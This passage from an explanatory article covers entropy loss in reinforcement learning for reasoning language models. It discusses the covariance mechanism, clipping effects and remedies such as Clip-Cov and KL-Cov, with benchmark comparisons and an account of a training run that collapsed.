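Researchers have studied the loss of entropy in reinforcement learning much more closely than loops. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families without a KL penalty. After only 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The researchers fitted the relation

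$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is performance, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If entropy starts at 0.3, measured with natural logarithms, and falls by 73%, the formula gives 76% of the possible gain. When entropy reaches zero, performance can't rise above $b-a$, so the model appears to run out of room to improve.

The cause is easiest to see for a single token. If an update changes the raw score of each possible token $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, entropy changes by approximately

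$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{i\sim p}(\log p_i,\delta_i).$$

Entropy therefore falls when the update favours tokens that were already probable. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Adding 0.5 to the first token's score lowers the entropy to 0.56 bits, while adding it to the second token's score raises the entropy to 0.87 bits. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to reproducing the work with the training program verl, Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed positive in practice. Correct answers apparently consisted mostly of tokens the models already favoured.

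Minor settings also affect entropy. GRPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability, a step called clipping. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it, even if the rewards are random. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the number format used for the calculations also affects entropy.

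Entropy and performance both change as training continues, so the fitted relation between them doesn't prove that losing entropy improves a model or eventually stops the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some researchers try to prevent entropy loss, while others have improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy. Losing entropy may still have a less visible drawback, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy also had less reliable confidence in their answers.

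### Remedies and their limits

Clip-Higher, a simple remedy, loosens the limit on increases in a token's probability, so the probability of rare tokens can grow more. Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that contribute most to the positive covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method penalises large changes in the tokens' probabilities. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

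| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After entropy levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov also had the highest reported averages, but these aren't simple means of the seven benchmark scores. A simple mean would put Clip-Cov first for the smaller model, so the difference between the two methods at that size isn't convincing. verl's guide claims gains on all benchmarks, but Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on one benchmark at each model size.

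Later methods control entropy in other ways. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) rejects some samples so that entropy follows a chosen curve. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) uses the finding that correct answers sampled at a high temperature can slow or reverse the loss of entropy. Both papers report better results than existing methods, but these are the developers' own comparisons.

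High entropy can also cause problems. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that Clip-Higher prevented entropy from collapsing in Qwen3-8B, but performance later stalled. Early in training, the model was often uncertain at words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Later, its uncertainty was concentrated at words such as "so" and "let", which belonged to rigid reasoning templates. A model can therefore have high entropy and still repeat the same pattern.

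### Low entropy without loops, and breakdown despite a remedy

A model can have low entropy without producing token loops. If it solves every problem with one fixed, correct method, its entropy is close to zero, but its answers need not repeat anything. Loops can also occur while average entropy barely changes. If 2% of all tokens are in loops with zero entropy and the rest average 0.40 bits, the overall average is still 0.39 bits.

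*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives an example of low entropy without a breakdown. It compared several reinforcement learning methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its final models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with greedy decoding. The best 7-billion-parameter model solved 77.2%. No method ranked first at both sizes and on every measure.

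Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy of all methods at 3 billion parameters, but its 7-billion-parameter run failed. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 updates and never recovered. Answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once almost every answer was wrong, most updates gave the model no difference in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely took effect. Negative examples, which normally discourage bad answers, no longer helped because there were hardly any good answers to compare them with.

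*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a Clip-Cov run that improved early and later suffered a collapse in answer length. According to the collection, Clip-Cov slows some collapses but doesn't prevent all of them. Length alone doesn't identify the cause, since an answer that reaches the limit may be stuck in a token loop or may wander without finishing. To tell which happened, a developer has to keep the failed answers and measure their repetition.
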